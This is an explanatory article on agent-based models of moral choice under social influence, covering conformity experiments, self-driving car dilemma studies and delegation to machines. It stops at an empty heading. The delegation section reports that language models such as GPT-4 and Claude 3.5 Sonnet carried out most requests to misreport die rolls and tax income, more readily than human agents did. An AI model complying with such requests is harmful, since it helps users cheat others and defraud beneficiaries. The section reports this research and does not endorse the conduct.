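# Agent-based modelling of moral decisions with social influence

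## What agents, principals, dilemmas and social influence are

Agent-based modelling of moral decisions with social influence uses computer simulations to study how moral choices spread through a group of people. The modeller creates many simulated individuals, gives each one a rule for choosing between options that all do some harm, and lets each see some of the others' choices. The field borrows from social psychology, where experimenters have measured since the 1930s how much people follow one another, and from research on machines that make choices for their users.

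The owner of a self-driving car might have to set in advance what it will do if five pedestrians cross in front of it in a tunnel. It can swerve into the wall, which may injure or kill her, or drive on into the pedestrians. Before she picks a setting, she hears what other owners picked. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) put participants in roughly this position in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, and the participants' settings leaned towards what the others had reportedly done.

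### Two meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" has two meanings here. In law and economics, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. The car is an agent in this sense, and its owner is the principal. Software that acts for one principal, its user, is called a *personal agent*. In a simulation, an agent is one of the many individuals whose behaviour the program computes. A simulation agent that represents a human is called a *simulated person*, and it has no principal.

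People build personal agents and simulated people for different reasons. A personal agent is a product, or a plan for one, and the questions about it are whether its user would have made the same choice herself and whether she chooses differently because a machine will carry the choice out. A simulated person is a guess about human behaviour. Researchers use thousands of them to find out what a population would do if people followed some rule, for example whether a minority of owners who choose the wall would win the others over or give up. An engineer can check a personal agent by asking its user, but a simulated person has no user to ask, so the modeller has to compare its behaviour with that of real people.

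One model can contain both simulated people and their personal agents. In a simulated town of a thousand people who each own a car, for example, every owner could be a simulated person and every car that owner's personal agent. If the modeller removes the owners and lets the cars copy each other's settings directly, the model now describes machines influencing machines, and experiments on human conformity no longer support the copying rule.

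### One tunnel, two dilemmas

A *moral dilemma* is a choice in which every option harms someone or breaks a moral requirement. The best-known case is the trolley problem, posed by the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967, in which diverting a runaway tram saves five people and kills one. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a survey in which 89% of respondents would sacrifice one person to save five, but only 12% would push a man to his death for the same result. Most respondents were clearly considering something besides the number of lives, which is the same in both versions.

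In the tunnel dilemma, de Melo and colleagues call the wall the *utilitarian choice* because it puts fewer people at risk. They use the term only as a label and take no position on whether the choice is right.

A *social dilemma* is a conflict between what benefits one person and what benefits the group. It does not have to involve a threat to anyone's life. For example, each fishing crew gains by catching more fish, but if every crew does so, the stock collapses. The standard two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both refuse than if they both cooperate.

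The tunnel can be a social dilemma too. De Melo and colleagues illustrate this with four owners who choose their settings at the same time, and with points for how well each owner fares:

- If all four choose the pedestrians, each gets 8 points.
- If one chooses the wall and three choose the pedestrians, the one gets 4 and the others get 12 each.
- If all four choose the wall, each gets 16.

The simplest rule that fits these figures is that every owner who chooses the wall adds 4 points to everybody's score, and every owner who chooses the pedestrians keeps an extra 8. On that rule, switching from the wall to the pedestrians always gains the switcher 4 points and costs each of the other three 4. A purely self-interested owner therefore switches, and so do the rest, and they all land on 8 when they could have had 16. (The points are only an illustration. In the experiments themselves the participants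 saw probabilities of injury, since the researchers doubted that it made sense to put a price on lives.)

One owner's setting benefits other owners, plausibly because they sometimes walk. In a town where every car is set to hit the wall rather than pedestrians, everyone is safer on foot but at more risk in a car. An owner who never walks gets none of this benefit, so she faces no social dilemma. She still faces the moral dilemma, as would the owner of the only self-driving car in the world.

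This overlap makes the owner's choice hard to interpret. If she picks the pedestrians, she may believe it is morally right for a car to put its passengers first, or she may expect the other owners to protect themselves and not want to be the one with 4 points. If she picks the wall after hearing that most owners did, she may be returning a favour or taking their choices as a sign of what is right.

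### Why people follow others

*Peer influence* is a change in one agent's choice or opinion caused by the choices or opinions of others. Psychologists usually divide it into two kinds, following *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955). *Informational influence* is accepting what others say or do as "evidence about reality". *Normative influence* is going along with what others expect, typically to gain their acceptance or avoid their disapproval. Either kind can lead to *conformity*, which is moving one's answer towards that of a majority.

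The classic demonstration of informational influence uses a point of light in a dark room. The light is still but seems to move, an illusion that the encyclopedia entry *Autokinetic Effect* attributes partly to tiny eye movements. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, Sherif (1935) told people that the light would move and asked them to estimate how far, 100 times. Nineteen people did this alone. Each settled into a personal range of estimates, and these ranges differed widely. One person's median estimate was about a third of an inch, while another's was over nine and a half inches.

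Then Sherif had people call out their estimates in groups of two or three. In the pairs who had first judged alone, the partners' medians had started between 2 and 7 inches apart. After three sessions together, the gap was under an inch in every pair. Other pairs judged together from the start and agreed almost at once. When Sherif later tested the members of those pairs alone, they kept the group's scale even with nobody left in the room to please, and their medians were still within three quarters of an inch of each other.

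*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) studied social influence on a task with little uncertainty. Male college students had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, which people working alone get wrong less than 1% of the time. Everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the subject spoke. The 123 subjects went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter never did, while some did on nearly every trial.

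Two variations are important for simulating conformity. In the first, a single opponent had almost no effect (3.6% errors), two opponents produced 13.6% errors and three produced 31.8%, but fifteen had no more effect than three. In the second, one ally who gave the right answer cut errors by three quarters. A model in which pressure simply grows with the number of people who disagree would reproduce neither result.

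Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern and still found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. They also asked political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, and measured 38% conformity. The political questions are probably closer to moral choices, because measurement cannot settle them.

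Asch's subjects conformed for different reasons. Some told him they had quickly concluded that the group was right and they were wrong, which is informational influence even with the lines in plain view. Others went along so as not to spoil his results, or to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves. The evidence is therefore more mixed than the classification in *Agent-Based Social Psychology* (Caticha and Vicente, 2010), which puts Sherif under informational influence and Asch under normative.

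Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate normative from informational influence with Asch's line task. Over 24 trials with wrong majority answers, students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button still made 5.92, compared with fewer than one for Asch's subjects who judged alone. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the remaining errors to informational influence, though they admit that many of the students had not understood that their answers were anonymous. When the researchers promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, errors rose to 12.47, apparently because the students now felt like a team. About half of these students mentioned an obligation to the others.

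Timing also mattered. Students who wrote down and signed their own answer before hearing anyone else's averaged only 2.52 errors face to face. Similarly, Sherif had noticed that the estimates of people who first judged the light alone never converged quite as closely as those of people who began in a group. A car owner who has already committed to a setting may be harder to influence than one who first hears what the neighbours chose.

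*Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, from an open textbook, explains that informational influence normally changes what a person privately believes. An owner influenced in this way would keep the wall setting even if nobody could look it up, whereas normative influence should weaken when her setting is secret. Caticha and Vicente add a further kind, *referent informational influence*, in which people follow a group because they see themselves as members of it. They cite repeats of the Sherif and Asch experiments in which conformity dropped sharply once participants thought of the others as a different group. If that carries over to moral choices, a modeller has to decide whose choices count for each agent as well as how much they count.

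### What others do, what others approve of, and norms

What most owners choose can differ from what they think others should choose. De Melo and colleagues cite earlier research in which many people judged it appropriate for a car to save the most lives, but preferred to buy one that put its driver first. In that population, an owner who copies what others do would set the car to protect its driver, while an owner who seeks their approval would set it to save the most lives.

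A *social norm* is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group follow and expect of one another. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, a person follows a social norm because she believes that others follow it and think she ought to as well. Putting up an umbrella in the rain is a common habit but not a social norm, because nobody thinks others ought to do it.

Researchers often use "norm" more loosely. Sherif's "norm" was a median guess about a light, and his subjects had no reason to think worse of anyone who guessed differently. De Melo and colleagues describe the choices of other drivers as "local social norms", although their participants learned only what others had chosen, not what they approved of. An experiment of that design can show that people follow others' choices, but it would also have to measure what people think others expect to show that they follow a norm.

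### How an agent-based model runs

An *agent-based model* is a simulation in which many agents follow stated rules and the program computes the group outcome from their interactions. Each agent has a state, such as the setting of its car. A network determines which other agents it can see, and an update rule determines its next state from what it sees. The program applies this rule at each step, while the modeller records a group outcome, such as the share of cars that would hit the wall.

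For example, five simulated owners, A, B, C, D and E, sit in a circle, and each sees only the neighbour on either side (A and E are neighbours). A and C start with the wall setting, and the other three start with the pedestrian setting. An owner switches if both neighbours have the opposite setting, and otherwise doesn't change. All five check their neighbours' settings, and then all five update at the same time.

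| | A | B | C | D | E | Owners choosing the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | wall | pedestrians | wall | pedestrians | pedestrians | 2 |
| Step 1 | pedestrians | wall | pedestrians | pedestrians | pedestrians | 1 |
| Step 2 | pedestrians | pedestrians | pedestrians | pedestrians | pedestrians | 0 |

At the start, A, B and C each sit between two people who disagree with them, so all three switch. B switches to the wall just as A and C switch away from it. B is then the only one of the three who chooses the wall, and switches back at the next step.

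If the two wall owners instead sit side by side, at A and B, each has an ally and nobody in the circle faces two opponents, so nothing ever changes. Both circles start with 40% wall owners, but the share falls to zero in the first and stays at 40% in the second. Nobody could distinguish the two circles using a survey that reported only the starting share.

The order of moves matters just as much. If the owners are seated as in the table but update one at a time, with B first, B sees two wall owners and joins them. A and C then keep their setting because B agrees with them, and the circle settles with three owners choosing the wall. The agents, network, rule and starting position are the same as in the table, but the final majority is the opposite one. People do not all reconsider at the same instant, so a result that depends on simultaneous updating deserves suspicion.

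The rule roughly copies Asch's finding about allies, in that one supporter is enough for an owner to hold out. But it makes opposition far too strong, because these owners always give in to two opponents, while Asch's subjects did so 13.6% of the time. A modeller could have each owner switch with a probability of 0.136 when facing two opponents. In the circle from the table, with simultaneous updating, no owner would then switch at the first step in about 64% of runs, and the modeller would have to run the simulation many times and report the spread of results.

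Even that treats everyone alike, but Asch found people to be very consistent, with some nearly always yielding and others never. Who is stubborn can decide the outcome. Under the original rule, if A and C never yield, B joins them and the circle settles at three for the wall. If only B never yields, support for the wall is gone after one step. An average rate of conformity hides this difference, which is a large part of the case for simulating individuals. The 13.6% also comes from students matching lines, so a modeller who applies it to owners and pedestrians is guessing until someone measures conformity in moral choices.

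## Self-driving cars: choices change when people learn what others chose

The tunnel experiments provide one such measurement. De Melo and colleagues ran them partly to test a prediction that Gogoll and Müller made in 2017, when they argued for taking the choice away from car owners.

### Why owners might all protect themselves

Gogoll and Müller compare two ways of deciding what a car does in a dilemma. Under a *personal ethics setting*, each owner chooses for herself. Under a *mandatory ethics setting*, the law requires every car to minimize total harm.

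Gogoll and Müller's argument appeals only to the car owner's interests. She is sometimes in her car and sometimes in the path of somebody else's, so she is safest overall if every car minimises total harm. But her setting controls only her own car, and whatever the other owners do, she is a little safer if that car puts her first. The other owners can reason the same way, so every car ends up protecting its owner and everybody faces more danger than if all cars were required to minimise total harm. They conclude that this mandatory setting would benefit even people who say they would never ride in a car that might sacrifice them. They doubt that manufacturers could solve the problem by agreeing on a standard, since it would go against what their customers want.

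The four-owner points from the previous section show the structure. The rule that fitted them gives one owner's points in every case:

| Other owners who choose the wall | Her points if she chooses the wall | Her points if she chooses the pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 20 |

The last column is always 4 points higher, so a purely self-interested owner doesn't need to know what the others chose. The argument is easy to test because telling such an owner what the others chose should not change her setting.

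The argument also assumes that owners don't influence each other. Suppose all four start with the pedestrian setting, at 8 points each, and one of them switches to the wall. If one other owner follows her, she is back at 8 points, and if two do, she has 12. Peer influence could therefore move a small group away from the pedestrian setting, though an owner in a large city could hardly count on others noticing her choice.

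There are other reasons to doubt the prediction. De Melo and colleagues point to decades of experiments in which people often cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even though defecting would have left them better off. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of Germans how self-driving cars should manoeuvre in ordinary traffic, and found them willing to accept some risk for the benefit of other road users. Krügel suggests in the preprint that the social dilemma may be less severe when harm is a risk rather than a certainty. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* instead argues against both kinds of ethics setting and for having none.

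### How risk changes the setting

De Melo and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first experiment, a computer script played three other car owners. The researchers told participants that these owners were programming their cars at the same time, made participants wait about 30 seconds for the others to "join", and explained the deception afterwards. Each participant chose a setting, then watched an animation in which five pedestrians stepped out in a tunnel and the car did as programmed. Participants then learned what the three others had supposedly chosen, and could reprogram the car before the next scenario.

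The first three experiments were mainly about risk. In Experiment 1, with 94 participants, the driver and the pedestrians always faced the same chance of serious injury, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Participants chose the wall less often as the risk went up. Someone who cared only about minimising expected injuries would choose the wall every time, because it endangered one person instead of five. The participants evidently also cared about their own danger.

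In Experiment 2, 276 participants each faced all nine combinations of a 10%, 50% or 90% risk to the driver and to the pedestrians. They tended to choose the wall when the driver's risk was low, and were less willing to when it was medium or high. They also chose the wall more often when the pedestrians' risk was high, and the effects of the two risks interacted.

Calling the wall the utilitarian choice is questionable in one of these combinations. If the driver faces a 90% risk and each of the five pedestrians faces 10%, hitting the wall causes 0.9 injuries on average and driving on causes 0.5. De Melo and colleagues admit in a footnote that a utilitarian might protect the driver when the pedestrians' risk is quite low.

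In Experiment 3, 111 participants could set their cars to always hit the wall, never hit it, or hit it only when the pedestrians' risk was above a threshold they chose with a slider. They did this for five levels of risk to the driver. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk, but more slowly, and stayed below it at all five levels.

For comparison, an owner who cares equally about all six people should switch when the pedestrians' risk exceeds a fifth of her own. If her own risk is 90%, her threshold would be 18%. An owner whose threshold equals her own risk is treating her injury as equal to five of theirs. By this measure, the average participant valued her own safety more than any one pedestrian's, but less than five times as much.

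The average threshold could easily mislead a modeller. Owners who always chose the wall were assigned a threshold of 0, and those who always chose the pedestrians were assigned 100. An average of 50 could therefore come from a population in which everyone switches at 50%, or from one in which half the owners always choose the wall and the other half never do. A simulation that gave every owner the average threshold would be badly wrong about the second population.

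### What participants did after learning about others

In Experiment 4, de Melo and colleagues divided 200 new participants into two groups and gave each group different information about other people's choices. The driver's risk was always 90%. Before each of the three scenarios, participants read what share of people in "previous studies" had chosen the wall. After each scenario, they learned what the three scripted owners had chosen.

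| Risk to pedestrians | Group with utilitarian others: share said to choose the wall | Scripted owners who chose it | Group with nonutilitarian others: share said to choose the wall | Scripted owners who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 2 of 3 | 5% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 70% | 3 of 3 | 20% | 0 of 3 |
| 90% | 85% | 3 of 3 | 35% | 1 of 3 |

Participants whose peers were utilitarian chose the wall more often. The University of Southern California's account, *What Might Sheep and Driverless Cars Have in Common?* (Blumenthal, 2021), reports that about 50% of participants were willing to risk their own health when they heard that their peers had done so, up from about 30%. The text of the original article gives only a test statistic for this difference, with the averages in a graph and a supplement.

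That "rise" is a difference between two groups. Every participant received information about the others, so the 30% presumably belongs to those who heard that few people chose the wall. Jonathan Gratch, one of the researchers, told Blumenthal that caring peers pull people up and uncaring ones pull them down. He may well be right, but Experiment 4 had no uninformed group, so either effect alone could explain the whole 20-point gap.

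The information given to the two groups always differed by 50 points, and their choices differed by about 20, or about 4 points for every 10 points of difference in the information. Modellers need this kind of estimate, but this one comes from only two groups and includes any effect the scripted owners had.

The statistics contain a slip. A comparison of two groups has one numerator degree of freedom, so with 200 participants the test should read F(1, 198). The article prints F(2, 396) = 12.39, with p = .001. That p-value fits F(1, 198), whereas F(2, 396) would give a far smaller one, so the analysis was probably right and the printed numbers wrong. The effect is statistically significant either way. (The degrees of freedom in Experiments 2 and 3 don't quite match the stated samples either. Those in Experiment 3 imply 113 participants instead of 111.)

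Participants' group accounts for only about 6% of the variation between them. If the groups were equal in size, such a small effect with a 20-point gap suggests that many participants made the same choice in all three scenarios, which would resemble the consistency that Asch found.

In the earlier Experiment 2, de Melo and colleagues varied whether the other owners were utilitarian, nonutilitarian or neutral, and found no significant effect. They mention this in a footnote and describe Experiment 4 as a better and more focused design. That may be true, but the evidence for social influence in the tunnel scenario is one significant result after one null result, and another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies much on it.

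### Why they followed

If participants had been purely self-interested players of the game in the first table, the information would have had no effect. The experiment leaves open several explanations for the effect it did have. Participants may have taken the percentages as evidence of what was right (informational influence) or wanted to fit in (normative influence). They may have been returning the generosity of the other owners. Or they may have guessed from a sentence about "previous studies" which answer the researchers regarded as normal.

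Anonymity makes normative influence less likely, since nobody could identify a participant and disapprove of her. Normative influence is still possible, because some participants may not have realized they were anonymous, just as many of Deutsch and Gerard's students didn't.

The percentages and the scripted owners also always pushed participants in the same direction, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the two influences. But participants saw the scripted owners' choices only after each scenario, so only the percentages could have influenced their first choice. De Melo and colleagues varied the order of the scenarios and published the participants' data, so anyone could estimate the effect of the percentages by comparing the two groups on first choices alone.

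The main weakness is that participants made their choices on a website, where they were in no danger and weren't even playing for points. De Melo and colleagues stress that people often chose the wall even when the others didn't, contrary to Gogoll and Müller's prediction. But that prediction was about owners whose own lives were at stake, and three scenarios in one sitting gave generosity little time to wear off. We can't tell from a hypothetical experiment whether the participants who chose the wall against the majority were really willing to make the sacrifice or just liked to see themselves that way.

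All the participants were also programming a machine. It is unknown whether they would have followed others as much if they had been driving themselves, though researchers have compared direct and delegated choices in other games.

### Conformity when the chooser is safe

In most experiments on moral conformity, the dilemma is about sacrificing a stranger, and the participants are in no danger, even hypothetically. If they still move towards the majority, they can hardly be repaying other people's generosity.

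Kundu and Cummins (2013) applied Asch's method to moral decisions in *Morality and conformity* and found that participants followed the majority, as they had in Asch's experiments. Paruzel-Czachura and Wojciechowska did the same over Zoom with 120 participants, who answered either alone or in a call with strangers who had been secretly told what to say. The strangers had an effect overall, but only on half of the individual dilemmas. A simulation with one conformity rate for all moral questions would not reproduce this difference between dilemmas.

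Other people can influence moral judgments without being present. In Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory's *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, 363 people rated decisions in trolley-like dilemmas online, first on their own and then after seeing other people's ratings. Their second ratings moved towards the group's. Kelly, Ngo and colleagues (2017) found in *Moral conformity in online interactions* that peers' opinions influenced moral judgments more when they came with rational justifications. This suggests informational influence, because a justification gives people something to consider beyond how many others hold a view.

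### Which majorities people follow

Which answer the majority chose may matter too. Psychologists call an answer to a trolley dilemma *deontological* if it follows a moral principle, such as not killing an innocent person, even when breaking the principle would save more lives. A *consequentialist* answer is based on the outcome, and in these dilemmas it is the utilitarian choice.

Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, showed some participants made-up figures in which most earlier participants had chosen either the deontological or the consequentialist option. The rest saw no figures. In two studies, people conformed strongly to deontological majorities and hardly at all to consequentialist ones.

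Hennig and Rebholz write in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research* that Bostyn and Roets explained this as a strategic shift in what people said, but had only measured judgments made after participants saw the figures. Hennig and Rebholz therefore designed a test that also records people's first judgments. With Hütter, they preregistered a follow-up, publishing their plan in advance.

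First judgments matter because one majority can change more answers than another even if everybody is equally easy to influence. Suppose 80% of people choose the utilitarian option when left alone, and anyone who disagrees with a majority switches to its view 20% of the time. A deontological majority then changes the answers of 16% of the population, because 80% disagree with it, while a utilitarian majority changes only 4%, because 20% disagree with it. An experimenter who looked only at the final answers might conclude that deontological majorities were four times as persuasive.

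Marton-Alper and colleagues did measure people's initial inclinations. According to a passage from their paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are utilitarians more conformist?* (2022), people with utilitarian inclinations conformed more, and more often, than people with deontological ones. This may be the same effect that Bostyn and Roets found. When there are only two options, a deontological majority can change the choices only of people who would otherwise have chosen the utilitarian option. If those people conform readily, deontological majorities will seem influential.

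It is unclear why utilitarians would give in more easily. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, suggests that utilitarianism may offer a more definite way to reach an answer, so its followers converge as people doing arithmetic do. That could explain why utilitarians agree with one another, but not why they would follow a majority that rejects their method.

Other results fit less well. In a master's thesis at the University of Lisbon, *The Good Child, the Virtuous Professor and Me*, Amaral (2020) first gave 151 participants three dilemmas to see whether they leaned utilitarian or deontological. They then answered six more after seeing the answers of either a fictional 41-year-old philosophy professor or a fictional nine-year-old boy. Utilitarian participants gave more utilitarian answers when the source was utilitarian, while deontological participants did not. The utilitarians were again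 the more responsive group, but here the source already agreed with them. Participants overall also agreed more with utilitarian sources than with deontological ones, the reverse of what Bostyn and Roets's result would suggest. Experiments in Russia also found the opposite asymmetry, with more conformity to consequentialist majorities.

### Advice from people and from AI

A car's owner might also get advice from a single source, such as a friend or a chatbot. Unlike a report of what others chose, advice is about what the owner *should* do.

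*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, compared human and AI advice in four studies. The first used nine sacrificial dilemmas and gave the advice with an explanation. Deontological advice made people choose the deontological option more often, while utilitarian advice had little effect. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

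The second study used everyday dilemmas with altruistic and egoistic options. This time, advice in either direction influenced participants, and AI advice was again about as persuasive as human advice. The third study gave participants an AI adviser and a human adviser at once. When the two agreed, participants mostly followed them. When they disagreed, the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed mattered more than who gave it.

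The fourth study used the before-and-after design that Bostyn and Roets's experiments lacked. People decided, received advice, and decided again. They were much more likely to change their minds if the advice went against their first choice, and in the sacrificial dilemmas this effect was stronger among people who had first made the utilitarian choice. So, at least for advice, the asymmetry also appears when the researcher knows each person's first choice.

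Wolff also reviews earlier experiments in which ChatGPT's moral advice changed people's choices whether or not it came with reasons. Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, found that justifications strengthen the influence of peers. Perhaps people assume a machine has good reasons even if it doesn't state them. If so, a car that recommends a setting to its owner could influence her a good deal without making any argument. Participants in the ChatGPT experiments also underestimated how much the advice had influenced them, even though they knew it came from a machine.

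### What an asymmetry would do to a model

A small difference in how easily people switch can decide the outcome of a simulation. Suppose that in each round every simulated person sees the choice of one other person, picked at random. If they disagree, somebody who holds the deontological answer switches with probability *a*, and somebody who holds the utilitarian answer switches with probability *b*. If *x* is the share of utilitarian answers, the expected change in one round is

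(*a* − *b*) × *x* × (1 − *x*).

When *a* and *b* are equal, the expected change is zero. But if *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, the utilitarian share shrinks from any starting point short of 100%. Starting from 90%, it falls to 50% in a little over 20 rounds and then keeps falling towards zero.

Bostyn and Roets showed their participants figures for a whole group, however, and a model can do the same. In such a model, every simulated person sees the overall shares, and only deontological majorities have any influence. If 90% start as utilitarians, nobody ever switches, but if 40% do, the utilitarians gradually disappear. This model and the earlier one are both reasonable readings of "people conform to deontological but not consequentialist majorities", yet when 90% start as utilitarians, the earlier model ends with almost none and this one doesn't change. The modeller therefore has to decide what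 each person sees before the asymmetry has a definite meaning.

The asymmetry may not apply to car owners. Trolley dilemmas make people choose between obeying a rule against killing and saving more lives, while the tunnel dilemma makes owners choose between their own safety and other people's. Deontological participants were not following a rule of "protect yourself first", so someone who refuses on principle to push a stranger off a bridge could still choose the wall, which harms only herself. The altruistic and egoistic options in Wolff's second study are a closer match, and there advice worked in both directions. To find out whether the same is true in the tunnel, researchers would have to repeat Experiment 4 with a third group that hears nothing about the other owners.

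## Delegated dice rolls: how instructions change when a machine carries them out

Participants in the tunnel experiments gave instructions to a car instead of driving it themselves. Experiments with dice, taxes and bargaining games show that people's instructions to a machine often differ from their own behaviour. In some of these experiments the instructions are less honest, and in others they are fairer. An engineer who reads a user's settings may therefore not learn how that user would have acted.

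### Ten rolls and sixty cents

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen, one at a time, and reported each number, earning one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

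In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or left all ten reports to a simple program. Those who delegated used one of three methods, which the researchers assigned at random:

- With rules, the participant stated what the program should report for each number from one to six.
- With training examples, she picked one of three sets of earlier reports for the program to learn from. The reports in the first set always matched the die, those in the second were sometimes too high, and those in the third were all sixes.
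- With a goal, she turned a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant herself | 95% |
| A program following her rules | about 75% |
| A program trained on her chosen examples | about 50% |
| A program following her goal | about 15% |

In a second study, with 801 new participants, people in the delegation groups could also choose to report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, whichever method they had, and they were about as honest as people who had been required to delegate. If the program had mainly attracted people who wanted an excuse to cheat, those who chose it should have been less honest.

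Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more with the examples and the dial, because lying damages a person's view of herself as honest and both methods let her get a false report without asking for one. She may still know what the program will do. When the researchers asked a separate group what a program would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common answers were correct.

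The 15% figure needs careful reading because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have landed there 14% of the time. Random turning can't fully explain the results, though. It would have sent only one in six of the other participants all the way to profit, whereas *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, puts the proportion at between a third and a half. The pattern also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. People did use the dial to cheat, but some of the 85% not counted as honest may have turned it slightly without meaning much by it.

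### Written instructions, and who carries them out

People now mostly instruct machines in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 principals each wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a chatbot. Based on the intentions they later reported, about 25% of the instructions were dishonest, roughly the same rate as with rules. There was no evidence that they asked the chatbot to cheat more than they asked the human.

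The big difference was that GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models, obeyed requests to cheat far more often than people did. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people. The human agents earned a bonus for reporting what the principal wanted, so refusing cost them money. According to the Max Planck Institute, they still carried out 42% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, compared with 93% for GPT-4. The difference remained when the researchers gave people the instructions written for a chatbot and GPT-4 the ones written for people.

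A fourth study replaced the die roll with a tax declaration. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay the Red Cross 35% of what they declared. This time, principals asked for slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they wanted a chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%. When principals wanted to declare nothing, human agents complied 26% of the time and machines 61%.

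Machines and people both refused outright in 35% of these cases, declaring the full income. Human agents compromised by declaring part of the income in 39% of cases, compared with 4% for machines. Some of these compromises may have been misunderstandings, but human intermediaries evidently sometimes modify an instruction instead of simply following or refusing it.

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a warning would stop the models from cheating. They used GPT-4, its successor GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. Without a warning, Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating in the die task, and each of the others with 98%. The researchers then tried three messages:

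- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity
- a reminder that misreporting the die is dishonest
- an outright ban on misreporting the die "under any circumstances"

The researchers placed each message either in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is hidden from users, or at the end of the principal's own instruction. GPT-4 became mostly honest under all six combinations of message and position. The three newer models still mostly cheated under five of them, and became mostly honest only when the ban came at the end of the principal's instruction. In the tax task, all three messages generally worked when they came at the end of the instruction, except with Llama.

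The most effective warning is awkward for a company that wants to prevent cheating, because it has to name the particular kind of cheating and sits in the part of the prompt that the user normally writes. A user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add it. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these compliance rates may not apply to current models, but the findings about what people ask for don't depend on the model.

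### When delegating makes people fairer

Before their tunnel experiments, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch had found that delegation had the opposite effect on principals. In *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (2016), 194 people each received 20 lottery tickets and offered some of them to another player. In the *ultimatum game*, both players got nothing if the other player rejected the offer. In the *impunity game*, the person making the offer kept her share either way. Some participants made the offer directly, while others programmed an agent to make it. Participants also differed in whether they believed they were dealing with a person or with an agent that represented a person.

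Participants who acted through an agent offered 7.09 tickets on average, compared with 6.33 for those who acted directly. But participants offered only 6.29 tickets to somebody else's agent, compared with 7.13 to a person. If the two effects simply add up, they roughly cancel when both sides use agents, and offers would be about as generous as if nobody delegated. This casts doubt on De Melo and colleagues' suggestion that dealings between agents could make society fairer.

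They attributed the lower offers to social distance, because an agent makes the person behind it seem further away. Later work supports the idea that people treat machines as outsiders. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, De Melo and Terada (2019) found that people cooperated less with machines than with humans, but that the difference disappeared when a machine's virtual face showed cooperative emotions, such as joy after both sides cooperated.

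The 2016 explanation for the higher offers was reputation. An agent might represent its user in many encounters, so she would want it to make a good impression. This doesn't fit the experiment very well, because the participants were anonymous and played each game only once.

*Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (2018), by the same researchers, offers a better explanation. Participants received unfair offers and had to accept or reject them. They rejected more offers when an agent would deliver their answer, but also when there was no agent and they had to decide in advance how to respond to each possible offer. The effect seems to come from deciding in advance, which people also have to do when they instruct an agent.

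"Fairer" behaviour in these experiments isn't always kinder. Someone who rejects an unfair offer in the ultimatum game gives up her own share to deprive the other player of his. In another of the 2018 experiments, people who programmed an agent to negotiate with an unfair opponent were less likely to reach any agreement.

In the first experiment of *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), groups of four played a social dilemma about car air conditioning. Each player was more comfortable with it on, but leaving it off saved energy, which was better for everybody. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, half of the 96 participants made their choice when the car stopped, while the other half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed the car chose to turn the air conditioning off more often.

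Gratch says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had expected programming to make people more selfish, because earlier research suggested that acting through human representatives might do so. The researchers concluded that programming makes the immediate reward less prominent. According to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, programming still increased cooperation when participants could reprogram the car during the game, and it also did so in an abstract game without cars. Participants changed their programs in response to how the others behaved, so social influence still affected them when they delegated.

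Other researchers have also seen delegation increase cooperation. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) studied a game in which group members contribute to avoid a shared loss. Groups cooperated more and avoided the loss more often when artificial agents played for the participants, though the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people. Someone who copies what she thinks others are doing could therefore become less generous just because she hears that they have delegated.

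### How both results can be true

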